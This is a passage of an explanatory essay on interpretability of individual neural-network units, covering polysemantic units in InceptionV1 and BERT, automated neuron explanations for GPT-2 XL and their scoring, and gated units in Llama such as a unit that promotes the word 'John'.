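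The table has no pictures of a cat or a car without a V shape. These would be at least as useful, because the predictions would be reversed. If the unit responds only to V shapes, it should not fire for a cat curled up in a ring with its face hidden, or for a car seen squarely from the side. If it fires for them anyway, the old label was partly right. One could also start with a plain V drawn in black lines and add whiskers, fur or headlights one at a time. The simpler version of Cammarata's claim would be favoured if the activation hardly changed, while a large increase would favour the version in which the unit fires more strongly for cats and cars than for other V shapes.

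"V shape" describes an appearance rather than a kind of object, as does "small dark moving thing" for the frog's fibre. The units that changed labels in Zhou, Bau and colleagues' retrained network were already a hint that descriptions of appearance often suit image networks better than names of objects.

A person who picks the test pictures may still miss what drives the unit. Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* describes the same worry about brain cells in animals. In it, Binxu Wang calls it a trap to name a cell a "cat neuron" because it responded to a cat. Wang and Carlos Ponce use an image generator and let each cell's responses determine the next pictures. Feature visualization is similar, and for 4e:55 it produced whiskers. The whiskers don't refute the V, since a picture that drives a unit as hard as possible may contain everything that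 raises its activation even slightly, but a complete account has to include them.

### Looking at the weights

With an artificial unit, we can also ask how the network builds the response. Olah and colleagues knew this very well. For InceptionV1's curve detectors, they offered seven kinds of evidence:

1. Images generated to excite the unit contain curves.
2. So do the photographs that excite it.
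3. It responds to artificial curves of the right orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When a picture rotates, the unit gradually stops firing and the unit for the next orientation takes over.
5. The incoming weights spell out a method for finding curves.
6. The units that receive its output detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. When the researchers set all the weights by hand to follow that method, the result behaved much like the original.

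*Curve Detectors*, a longer study of these units, also sorted pictures at different levels of activation and found that any second function would have to be rare. Weak activations came from edges and angles, which nearly form a curve.

The fifth kind of evidence would help most with 4e:55. If the unit's main inputs are detectors for slanting edges, arranged so that they meet at a point, it has one method that works on any object. If its main inputs are a group of cat-part units and a separate group of car-part units, it has two methods, and the V is something that cats and cars happen to share. It could also have some of each. The unit's connections to the next layer matter too. A V could help the network recognise foxes, trains and pool tables, in which case we would expect strong weights to units for all of those. If the strong weights lead only to units for cats and cars, the rest of the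 network uses the unit's firing as a sign of cats and cars, whatever shape set it off.

Cammarata has moved towards this view. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as thinking of units less as nouns and more as "control flow", meaning that a unit often opens or closes a region of the network. On that view, the name we give 4e:55 matters less than which signals it lets through.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

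A V doesn't explain every odd unit. Cammarata offers a more general explanation, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a unit comes to detect something closely related to what it already detects, then extends again from there. One language-model unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He traces the idea to a passage in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the study of CLIP's units, which he also worked on.

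Each step makes sense, but the ends of the chain have nothing in common. No property of the text is shared by "iy" in a random word and "do it yourself" and absent from everything else. By the test that "V shape" has to pass, this unit responds to a list of separate things. Cammarata offers a reason why these items are on the list together, which he thinks matters more than whether we count them as one thing. In his terms, generalization groups things that are similar, whereas superposition groups unrelated things because they rarely appear together.

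This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, with a new way to address it. If a unit's history can explain the list of things it responds to, we have some grounds for predicting what else might be on the list. A unit that has come to respond to "do it yourself" might plausibly respond to "home improvement" or "handmade", and we'd be surprised to find it responding to Korean. But these predictions require a definite meaning for "close by", because with enough steps we could invent a history connecting any two concepts, including cats and cars.

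The idea is easier to test if researchers save a network at many points during training and check what a unit responds to at each one. If recursive generalization is right, the unit should start with one case and add others in the order of the chain, so "diy" should come before "do it yourself". If the accident Lecomte and colleagues describe is responsible, the unit should respond weakly to both unrelated features early in training, and the two responses should grow stronger together. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the least legible units he could find. He reports that they spread to cases close to the ones they already responded to, and that the network wasn't tangled.

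Some mixtures also turn out to have a simple explanation. Mowshowitz quotes a case from Cammarata, about a unit in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of scrambled-looking characters in web addresses and on some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had found an arbitrary mixture. But the strings were text in a common encoding, and when he decoded them he found "pr" words. The Bengali was also connected to "pr". Cammarata thinks that calling a unit polysemantic is often a claim about the observer, who hasn't found a good explanation yet. That's fair, but we can't assume it by default, because then no unit would ever count as mixed.

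### A cleaner InceptionV1

A retrained network provides the most direct evidence that a shortage of units wasn't to blame. When Olah and Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, hardly any units in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames faults in the design, which made the late layers do too much, and weak tools, which made the results look even worse. He then trained a version with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. It was no larger and used the same training pictures, but 99–100% of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret.

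If the old network had mixed its features because it had too few units, the new one should have had the same trouble. It had just as many features to store and just as little room. So the comparison counts heavily against a simple shortage as the explanation for that layer. It says less about 4e:55, which belongs to the old network and to a different layer. And a unit that is easy to interpret may still be a poor detector, as the monarch butterfly unit was. (Cammarata's claim that most units in large language models have one main job rests on separate audits, and so does his new count for GPT-2 XL.)

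He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one car unit that covered many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate units for specific cars. The small networks didn't combine unrelated things in one unit. This resembles what Hinton's six units did with 24 people, and it doesn't show that the small network represents nothing more specific than "car". A car unit, a unit for yellow things and a unit for city streets would all be easy to interpret. Together they could pick out a New York taxi, but nobody would discover this by examining the units one by one.

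## Explaining every unit in GPT-2 XL

Olah and Cammarata could look through many of InceptionV1's units themselves. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 feed-forward units, too many for anyone to examine by hand. So in 2023, Cammarata and others at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain each one from the passages that activated it most. Researchers at Google had shown in 2021 that such passages can be badly misleading.

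### One unit, three concepts

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an earlier language model, and took the 768 numbers its last layer produces as a summary of each sentence. They treated each number as a unit, although these are components of a layer's output, like those Haider and colleagues studied in Llama, rather than feed-forward units.

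What unit 221 seemed to detect depended on where the sentences came from:

| Source of the sentences | What the top-activating ones share |
|---|---|
| Questions on the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | Somebody takes an object out of a pocket or a briefcase |

Someone who had only the Quora questions would have called this a song unit, and nothing in those sentences would have raised any doubt.

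To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset a set came from, but not how Bolukbasi and colleagues had chosen the sentences. Two people judged each set:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
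| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators agreed on far fewer patterns in the random sets, so they were not just imagining patterns. But units averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets, and random directions looked as meaningful as units, as Szegedy and colleagues had found in image networks. Annotators also varied in how readily they saw a pattern. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 in 25 sets.

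Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences about similar things get similar vectors, so they form clusters. A unit's top-activating sentences lie furthest along its axis, and these often come from the same cluster. Suppose Quora's questions about songs lie near (5, 1) and its questions about programming near (2, 4), while the novels have a cluster about pockets near (5, −4) and one about greetings near (1, −3). A unit that outputs the first number will activate most on songs in Quora and on pockets in the novels. Its activation is about 5 in both cases, so we can't tell from the activation which topic a sentence is about.

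A simple classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which of the four datasets it came from, so the datasets do occupy different regions. There is also some evidence that clusters produce the patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how closely the distances among a unit's top sentences resembled the distances between near neighbours. The score was higher for sets of sentences with a pattern (0.026) than for sets without one (0.010), but both are very low on a scale that runs to 1.

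Trusting whichever dataset gives the highest activations often wouldn't establish what the song unit detects. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of datasets, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped 38% of the time. Unusual sentences don't explain the illusion either. The most unusual 1% of Quora questions made up 48% of the units' top tens, but the illusion remained after the researchers removed the most unusual 10%.

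Some units' activations were related to word frequency in the same way across datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into fifths by a unit's activation and checked whether the frequency of common words rose or fell steadily across the fifths. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of unit-word pairs, but it happened for 23% to 30% within a single dataset. About 1.6% of pairs showed a steady trend in the same direction in all four datasets, where chance would produce almost none. Because these trends span a unit's whole range of activation, reading the ten sentences that activate it most is a poor way to find them.

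### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave every explanation a score, so that nobody had to rely on whether it sounded right. Their method has three steps:

1. Run many short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and record the unit's activation on each token (a word or part of a word). Show GPT-4 the excerpts with the highest activations and ask for a short explanation. The Decoder gives an example about references to "movies, characters, and entertainment".
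2. Give the explanation to GPT-4 in a separate call, without the real activations, and have it predict the unit's activation on each token of some excerpts.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and around 0 if the predictions are useless.

The score depends heavily on which excerpts are used in the second step. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, point out that units fire rarely, so random text may give GPT-4 nothing to predict. If a unit fires in one excerpt in 1,000, ten random excerpts have only a 1% chance of containing a firing. Bills and colleagues therefore also used a mixture of random excerpts and ones that strongly activate the unit. Scores were higher on the mixture than on random text. This is to be expected, because GPT-4 wrote its explanations to fit strong activations,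 and most of the activity in random text is weak.

Most explanations scored badly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of 0.15, with lower scores in later layers. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but that most of these well-explained units were not very interesting. Cammarata now puts the share of interpretable units in that project at about 1.7% "by our most generous measure". That is about 5,200 units, so this measure must have been looser than a score of 0.8.

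A unit's score may be low because GPT-4 explained the unit poorly or because it made poor predictions from a good explanation. The unit may also have no short explanation, because it responds to many different things or to something that people have no word for. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, but theirs scored low too. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the unit responded to them. Scores fell sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger models.

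Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that GPT-4 could explain better than units. They started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction's weights to raise the correlation with GPT-4's predictions, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored an average of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for units in the same layer. Part of the gain comes from fitting the direction to the explanation, which isn't possible with a unit.

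A correlation also can't show whether the explanation captures what matters to the model. For this, Bills and colleagues proposed replacing the unit's real activations with the simulated ones:

ablation score = 1 − (change in the model's predictions with simulated activations ÷ change with the unit fixed at its average)

If replacing the unit's activations with the simulated ones changes the predictions by 0.02, and replacing them with their average changes the predictions by 0.10, the score is 0.8. Calculating this score takes a lot of computing, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. Neither score measures what later layers use the unit for. OpenAI gives the example of a unit that fires on full stops, which might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences.

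### Testing the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the highest-scoring explanations. They picked 300 units at random from the about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total, that had scores of at least 0.8.

They treated each explanation as a claim that the unit fires on everything it describes and on nothing else. To look for misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. To look for false alarms, they searched a large collection of text for things that made the unit fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed bad or ambiguous ones.

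On average, the units fired on 64% of the things their explanations described, and the explanations described 50% of the things that made the units fire. Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the 50% recall, because they grade the explanation as a prediction of the unit rather than the unit as a detector of the concept. A unit with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. A unit explained as firing on four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003".

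These tests count any activation above zero as a firing, which includes very weak activations because GPT-2 XL uses GELU. A higher threshold would probably remove some of the firings that the explanations failed to cover. It could not help with "Thursday" or "2003", which didn't activate the units even with the threshold at zero.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows how a poor explanation can get a high score. A unit fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten excerpts, five with the unit's highest activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the random ones does. The other five were chosen for containing "2000" and may not mention 2001 either. If none of the ten mentions 2001, the test can't expose the mistake.

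We can put numbers on this. Suppose the excerpts have 64 tokens each, or 640 in all, and "2000" appears five times with an activation of 10. GPT-4 predicts 10 for whatever the explanation covers and 0 for everything else:

| Explanation | What else is in the excerpts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "The years 2000 and 2001" | Nothing relevant | 1.00 |
| "The years 2000 and 2001" | One "2001", on which the unit outputs 0 | 0.91 |
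| "The year 2000" | 20 other words on which the unit outputs 1 | 0.98 |

Even when "2001" appears, the score stays above 0.9. In the bottom row, the explanation misses 20 of the unit's 25 firings, but those 20 are so weak that they hardly affect the correlation. Whether the explanation is bad depends on whether weak activations matter to the model, which the score doesn't measure.

Among the 300 explanations, those with higher scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). However, all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

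Huang and colleagues also tested whether the units had the effects their explanations suggest. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a unit represents the year, replacing its activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". The researchers used similar tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places, and replaced the activations of larger and larger groups of units.

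Choosing units by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for units related to numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing units whose activations followed the relevant words worked much better. In the first layer, the best 20% of units by this measure, more than 1,000 units, accounted for 80% of the effect. No single unit changed the model's behaviour in any of the tasks.

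A single unit may still matter. Arora and colleagues changed Llama's answer with their "say a capital" unit, but they scaled its activation up or down, while Huang and colleagues used only values that the unit takes on another normal input. When hundreds of units carry the same information, changing one by a normal amount may not change the answer. The results are stronger evidence against the explanations than against single units mattering, because choosing units by activation had produced better groups.

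### When an explanation needs explaining

Some explanations are hard to test because their predictions are unclear. For example, GPT-4 gave one explanation as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to" or similar wording, as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether mozzarella or lasagne counts.

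Even a one-word explanation can be ambiguous. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) presents a GPT-2 unit with the explanation "citations" as a success, because the unit's real activations agreed with the simulated ones. The sample text is a quotation in which Moses receives a command. A reader who took "citations" to mean references in an academic paper would have predicted no firing there. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. A program that checks for a number between 1900 and 2099 leaves no doubt about whether "2003" counts, but a program for "entertainment" would be hard to write.

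Explanations also tend to be too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every firing but also predicts many that don't happen, while "'stop' after 'don't'" makes no false predictions but misses the cases with "won't". EleutherAI argues that simulation scoring is biased in favour of the broad version. The made-up explanation about 2000 and 2001 benefits from the same bias.

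One remedy is to write new text from the explanation, as Ji and colleagues later did with pictures. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method of this kind called SASC, in which a language model writes text that fits the explanation. The score is the unit's average activation on this text minus its average activation on unrelated text, in standard deviations. On artificial test cases with a known explanation, SASC found the right one 88% of the time.

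The average can still hide a mistake. In the example about years, text that fits the explanation would mention 2001 about half the time, so the average activation would be about 5 instead of 10. If the unit normally fires on one word in 10,000, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so the wrong explanation scores 50 standard deviations and a correct one would score 100. Both scores look excellent, but reporting the share of examples that activate the unit, as Huang and colleagues did, makes the problem obvious.

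*NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to split a unit's responses into separate components, describe each one, and revise the descriptions after checking them against the unit's activations. In three language models, its explanations correlated better with the real activations than explanations written in a single pass. This makes sense for a unit with several meanings, because a single summary must either omit some of them or become too vague. But a longer explanation has more chances to match the activations, and correlation misses the same kinds of errors however the explanation was produced.

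*Beyond Top Activations* (2026) has people judge explanations on inputs from outside the top of a unit's activation range. The researchers chose 180 inputs and three raters per unit to keep the cost to about $2.20 per explanation. They expected their estimate of the correlation to have an error of around 25%, or around 20% if they also used a computer model's guesses about which inputs show the concept. At that price, checking one explanation for every unit in GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000.

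The stability test of Yan and colleagues would not reveal the BERT illusion, because 100 samples of Quora questions could all lead to the conclusion that unit 221 detects songs. To reveal it, researchers have to test the explanation on a different kind of text. For GPT-2 XL, they can at least look beyond the passages that activate a unit most strongly, because OpenAI also released random excerpts and excerpts from several levels of activation.

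### From 1.7% to 70%

In October 2026, Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. Hindustan Times reports that he examined a random sample of 500 units and now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. It compares this with the 1.7% he had managed to interpret in 2023.

Sampling error can't explain the difference. With 500 units, it amounts to about 4 percentage points either way, and 1.7% of 500 would be only eight or nine units, not 350. GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2019 either. What changed is how people looked at it and what they counted:

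| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | All 307,200 | A random 500 |
| Explainer | GPT-4, from each unit's strongest excerpts | Cammarata, working with current AI tools |
| Standard | Activations predicted from a short explanation match the real ones well enough | The unit has one main meaning |
| Threshold | A minimum score, the same for every unit | A judgement about which activations count |
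| Weak activations | Lower the score if the explanation fails to predict them | Need not count against a unit if they fit its main meaning |

The last two entries for 2026 follow what Cammarata wrote about a similar audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer language model. He says the share of units with one job depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what one counts as "one thing". He prefers to use each unit's own range of activations rather than apply one percentile to all of them. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but included a rough number because early readers felt lost without one.

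One of his examples is a unit for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Suppose that, in 640 tokens of text, a unit like this outputs 10 on five mentions of the *Titanic*, 3 on 100 other words about ships and steam, and 0 on the rest. Given the explanation "the *Titanic*", GPT-4 predicts 10 for the five mentions and 0 for everything else. Its predictions have a correlation of only 0.61 with the unit's activations, so the unit would fall well short of the 0.8 standard used in 2023. By the 2026 standard, it has one main meaning. Both verdicts are right, because the 2023 standard measures how well a short phrase predicts the activations, while the 2026 standard concerns whether the things that activate the unit belong together.

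The better tools probably account for part of the increase too. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, so a unit it failed to explain may still have had a good explanation. In Cammarata's example, the *Titanic* unit seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool looked only at the preceding words, but the unit was often detecting that the word "boat" would come next.

In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz likewise says that a comparison with the Qwen audit, where Cammarata's estimate is 90%, isn't like for like. That comparison is even less direct because the model changed as well. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a unit with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic.

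Bolukbasi and colleagues' results also suggest that a control group is needed. Their annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from BERT's units, but those patterns often disappeared in another dataset. There is more reason to expect GPT-2 XL's feed-forward units to have their own meanings than the numbers in BERT's output, because of the units' activation function. Still, it would help to know how many random directions in GPT-2 XL judges would rate as having one main meaning if they didn't know which were units.

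To compare the two counts by the same standard, researchers could also give the 2026 descriptions of the 500 units to a simulator, score its predictions on the 2023 excerpts, and then run Huang and colleagues' tests for misses and false alarms. If most of the descriptions scored well, better explanations would be the main reason for the rise from 1.7%. If most scored poorly, the looser standard would account for most of the rise, and "one main meaning" would be a poor guide to when a unit fires.

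## The "John" unit in Llama: what makes a unit fire and what it then does

The descriptions of GPT-2 XL's units mostly concern the text that makes a unit fire. A unit also has an effect when it fires, and that effect can be simpler than the list of causes. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, fires on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on text about the evangelist who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", though the two seem an even odder mixture than cats and cars. The unit does this by firing negatively, which GPT-2 XL's units can do only weakly, so we first need to look at how newer units work.

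### Two readings multiplied together

A unit in GPT-2 XL computes one weighted sum and applies GELU to it. A unit in Llama computes two weighted sums of the same input, each with its own weights. The activation function acts on one of them, the gate reading, and the unit multiplies the result by the other, the up reading:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU(z) = z ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) has a curve much like GELU's. It is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is very negative. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.3.

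*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces these gated units to a 2017 proposal by Dauphin and colleagues. Shazeer tried several versions in transformers in 2020 and found that they improved performance. The SiLU version, SwiGLU, is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, and *Prox* (2026) describes it as still the most widely adopted.

Each unit also has an output vector, a list of numbers fixed after training. The unit multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer takes in and adds to. If the output vector begins (0.1, −0.2) and the activation is −5.7, what the unit adds begins (−0.57, 1.14). The unit can only add a positive or negative multiple of its output vector.

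The two readings can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases:

| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

In the first two rows, the gate is open and the unit acts equally strongly in opposite directions. The unit therefore has two ways of being on, which the terms "on" and "off" don't distinguish. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of its activations poles. ReLU kept the negative side of CLIP's Trump unit from affecting later layers, but in Llama a strongly negative activation has its full effect.

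The last two rows show what leaks through a closed gate. The leak is usually small, but it grows with the size of the up reading. With a gate reading of −1.3 and an up reading of −20, the activation is about 5.6, as strong as in the first row. There is already some evidence that a closed gate can matter, because Kong and colleagues' grammar experiment, which set negative sums to zero, used three models with gated units.

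A threshold at zero would count the first and fourth rows as firings but miss the second, which is 20 times as strong as the fourth. A threshold that keeps only the top 0.5% of activations would miss the negative pole entirely. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that units in a recent Qwen model have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a gated unit needs a threshold at each end.

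It also affects how people count interpretable units. Cammarata, as quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. If every pole had one job but the two poles of each unit had unrelated jobs, 100% of poles but 0% of units would have a single job. Counting poles is reasonable, since they have opposite effects and a later layer can respond to each differently. But it makes the percentage hard to compare with one for GPT-2 XL, whose units have hardly any negative pole.

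### Unit 2760 in layer 28

The "John" unit is number 2760 in layer 28 of Llama's 32 layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, presents it as an example of a unit whose inputs look unrelated but whose output looks coherent. An existing automated description of the unit covers only the text that activates it and does not mention John.

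Shone and Dunlap report that the gate is open only when the unit's activation is negative. The unit then adds a multiple of −w, where w is its output vector, and this raises "John". Its positive activations must therefore all come from a closed gate, as in the fourth row of the table. Someone who collected the unit's highest activations in the usual way would find only these leaks and miss the passages where the gate is open and the unit raises "John".

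The minus sign is partly a matter of convention. If we reverse the sign of all the unit's up weights and of its output vector, an activation of −5.7 becomes 5.7 and w becomes −w, so their product is the same and the network behaves identically. But the unit now fires positively for John the Ripper, and the usual list of top-activating examples would include it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out this symmetry in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Reversing the gate weights as well would change the network, because SiLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. Whether the gate is open is therefore a fact about the unit, but we can interpret the sign of its activation only if we also know its output vector.

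### Does the unit add what it detects?

A unit could add "John" in both passages in at least two ways. It might respond separately to words about hacking and words about the Bible, and add the name in each case. Or earlier layers might already represent "John" as a likely answer, and the unit might respond to that and strengthen it. In the second case, the unit's inputs have something in common, but comparing the passages' words would not reveal it.

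Gerstner and Schütze have a method that can help to distinguish these. They compare the directions of a unit's three weight vectors, which determine its gate reading, its up reading and its output. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite ways and 0 if they are at right angles. This gives six classes:

| Up vector compared with output vector | Gate vector lines up with the output vector | Gate vector does not |
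|---|---|---|
| Same way | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite way | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| At right angles | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment unit adds more of what it detects, and a depletion unit removes some of it. The paper's example of conditional enrichment is a unit whose gate opens if the model predicts a verb, and whose up and output vectors both correspond to the word "review". When the gate is open, the unit makes "review" more likely if it already looks likely. If "review" looks unlikely, the up reading and the activation are both negative, and the unit makes it even less likely. Both poles of this unit therefore strengthen the model's existing prediction about "review".

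Gerstner and Schütze classified the units of 12 models using a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, as the cut-off. They call this relatively permissive, but two random directions in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream rarely have a cosine above even 0.05. In all 12 models, enrichment was more common in the early-middle layers, and later layers tended more towards depletion. They suggest that the enrichment units build up the model's representation of a person or thing before the model recalls a fact. The method uses only the weights, so it can cover every unit with little computation, but it doesn't show how often any of these situations arises in real text.

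Depletion units complicate the reading of firing as detection. If a unit detects "review" and then subtracts it, a strong firing does mean that "review" was present in the residual stream, but it also makes the model less likely to write "review". An accurate description of what makes the unit fire would then mislead readers about its effect.

The cosine between the "John" unit's up and output vectors helps show what the unit does. The output vector w points away from "John". If the up vector does too, the cosine is close to 1, and a negative up reading means that "John" was already present, so the unit would be strengthening an earlier guess. A cosine near zero would suggest that the unit responds to other clues and introduces the name. Many units will fall between these extremes. Gerstner and Schütze note that a unit that goes from "Ireland" to "Dublin" could look like an enrichment unit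 because the two words have similar vectors.

They also found many units in which the gate and up vectors are nearly at right angles but seem to represent the same concept, which they call double checking. Such a unit may make far fewer false detections than one that relies on a single clue, because it multiplies two readings and responds strongly only when both are high. Suppose two clues to a concept each appear by mistake in 10% of the passages where the concept is absent. If the mistakes are independent, both clues appear in only 1% of those passages.

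### Turning a vector into words

An output vector is a list of thousands of numbers, so researchers have to translate it before they can say it stands for "John". At the end of the network, a fixed table of weights W converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The simplest translation, known as the logit lens, applies W directly to a vector from an earlier layer. This works only if earlier layers represent things the same way the last one does.

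Shone and Dunlap use a newer method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the residual stream at the end. The effect depends on the passage, so they average it over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in the final residual stream ÷ change in the residual stream at this layer)

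J is a table of numbers, one for each pair of entries in the two vectors, and each layer has its own J. The average also covers different positions in the text and includes the effect on later tokens as well as the current one. To translate a vector v, one calculates WJv, which gives a score for every token, and takes the highest-scoring tokens.

The lens averages across passages to separate a vector's usual effect from its effect in any one passage. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score for "John" by 0.5 in a passage about the apostles, by 0.3 in one about passwords and by 0.1 in a recipe. The lens records the average, 0.3. If the push raised the score by 0.5 in half of all passages and lowered it by 0.5 in the others, the lens would record zero, even though the direction strongly affects the score in every passage.

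The sign of the activation matters here too, because a negative activation reverses the ranking of words. Suppose the lens gives the output vector w a score of −0.9 for "John", 0.1 for "table" and 0.4 for "seven". These scores are invented, but the calculation is real. Multiplying them by an activation of −5.7 gives about 5.1, −0.6 and −2.3, which moves "John" from the bottom of the list to the top. A person who translated w without checking the sign of the activation would name the unit after words that it suppresses.

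The Jacobian lens can reveal words that a model reaches on the way to an answer but doesn't write down. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* gives the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer "eight", the model has to get to "spider" first. Neuronpedia offers the lens for several open models.

### Three objections to studying units

Shone and Dunlap used this tool to re-examine three reasons researchers had given up on single units. The first is polysemanticity: units fire on unrelated inputs, as the famous cat-and-car unit does. The second is that a model's layers seem to represent the same concept in different ways. The third is that facts seem to depend on many units at once. Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations by switching units off and by moving a unit's output to a different layer.

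On the first objection, they found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with units firing on unrelated inputs, as the "John" unit does while still contributing only one thing.

Part of the result follows from how a unit works. Its output vector never changes, so it can't add "John" in one passage and "seven" in the next, except by switching from one pole to the other. The vector could still be a blend, however. If w were the sum of a direction for "John" and an unrelated direction for, say, the colour teal, every firing would add both. Later layers would need other evidence to work out which one was relevant, as with the overlapping codes in small networks. The 1% figure is evidence that such blends are rare. At that rate, we would expect about two in a circuit of 200 units, like the one that matches verbs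 to subjects in Llama.

The figure counts cases in which both concepts arrive together, so a unit whose two poles add different things would not contradict it. Like every count of polysemantic units so far, it also depends on a judgement about which concepts are unrelated. It is still more useful than a count based on inputs alone for finding out what later layers receive. Their input is the residual stream, which contains what the unit added but no record of why it fired.

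Shone and Dunlap answer the second objection by arguing that a unit's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Adding the output at a different layer is a good way to test this. If a vector that means "John" at layer 28 meant something else at layer 20, adding it at layer 20 should push the model towards some other word. One reason to expect the meaning to stay stable is that each layer adds to the residual stream without rewriting it. What a unit contributes at layer 10 is still there at layer 20 unless something removes it, and later layers have to be able to use it.

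This may be compatible with the J-lens, even though Gurnee and colleagues developed the lens partly because representations change between layers. Meanings could stay stable through the middle of a network and still differ from those at the end, where the logit lens takes its table of weights. Gurnee and colleagues report something similar in the models they studied, where abstract concepts give way in the final layers to representations closely tied to the next word.

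Finally, making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, so facts are distributed. But the units involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. The "Texas" and "say a capital" units that Arora and colleagues found in Llama fit this pattern, as do the nationality and generation units in Hinton's family-tree network.

It would help to know how often the other active units also have related meanings. In a passage about the Gospels, many units will relate to religion, whether or not they help produce the name of the fourth Gospel's author. Switching units off partly deals with this by showing which ones the answer depends on. If those units are much more closely related to the fact than other units active in the same passage, there is a strong case that facts can be read from units.

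### Finding harmful text and steering a model

A practical test is whether anyone can use the units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had either an AI agent or a simple similarity search choose units in several open models, using the passages that most activate each unit, its automated description and its J-lens translation. They did not train anything on labelled examples.

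These units generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did. This makes sense, because someone can ask for help with a crime without using any listed keyword, and a unit deep in a network responds to text that many layers have already processed. The units usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can combine thousands of units and learn how much weight to give each one. Even the sentiment unit did slightly less well than a classifier that used every unit. A single unit is still useful when nobody has labelled examples of the kind of harm in question.

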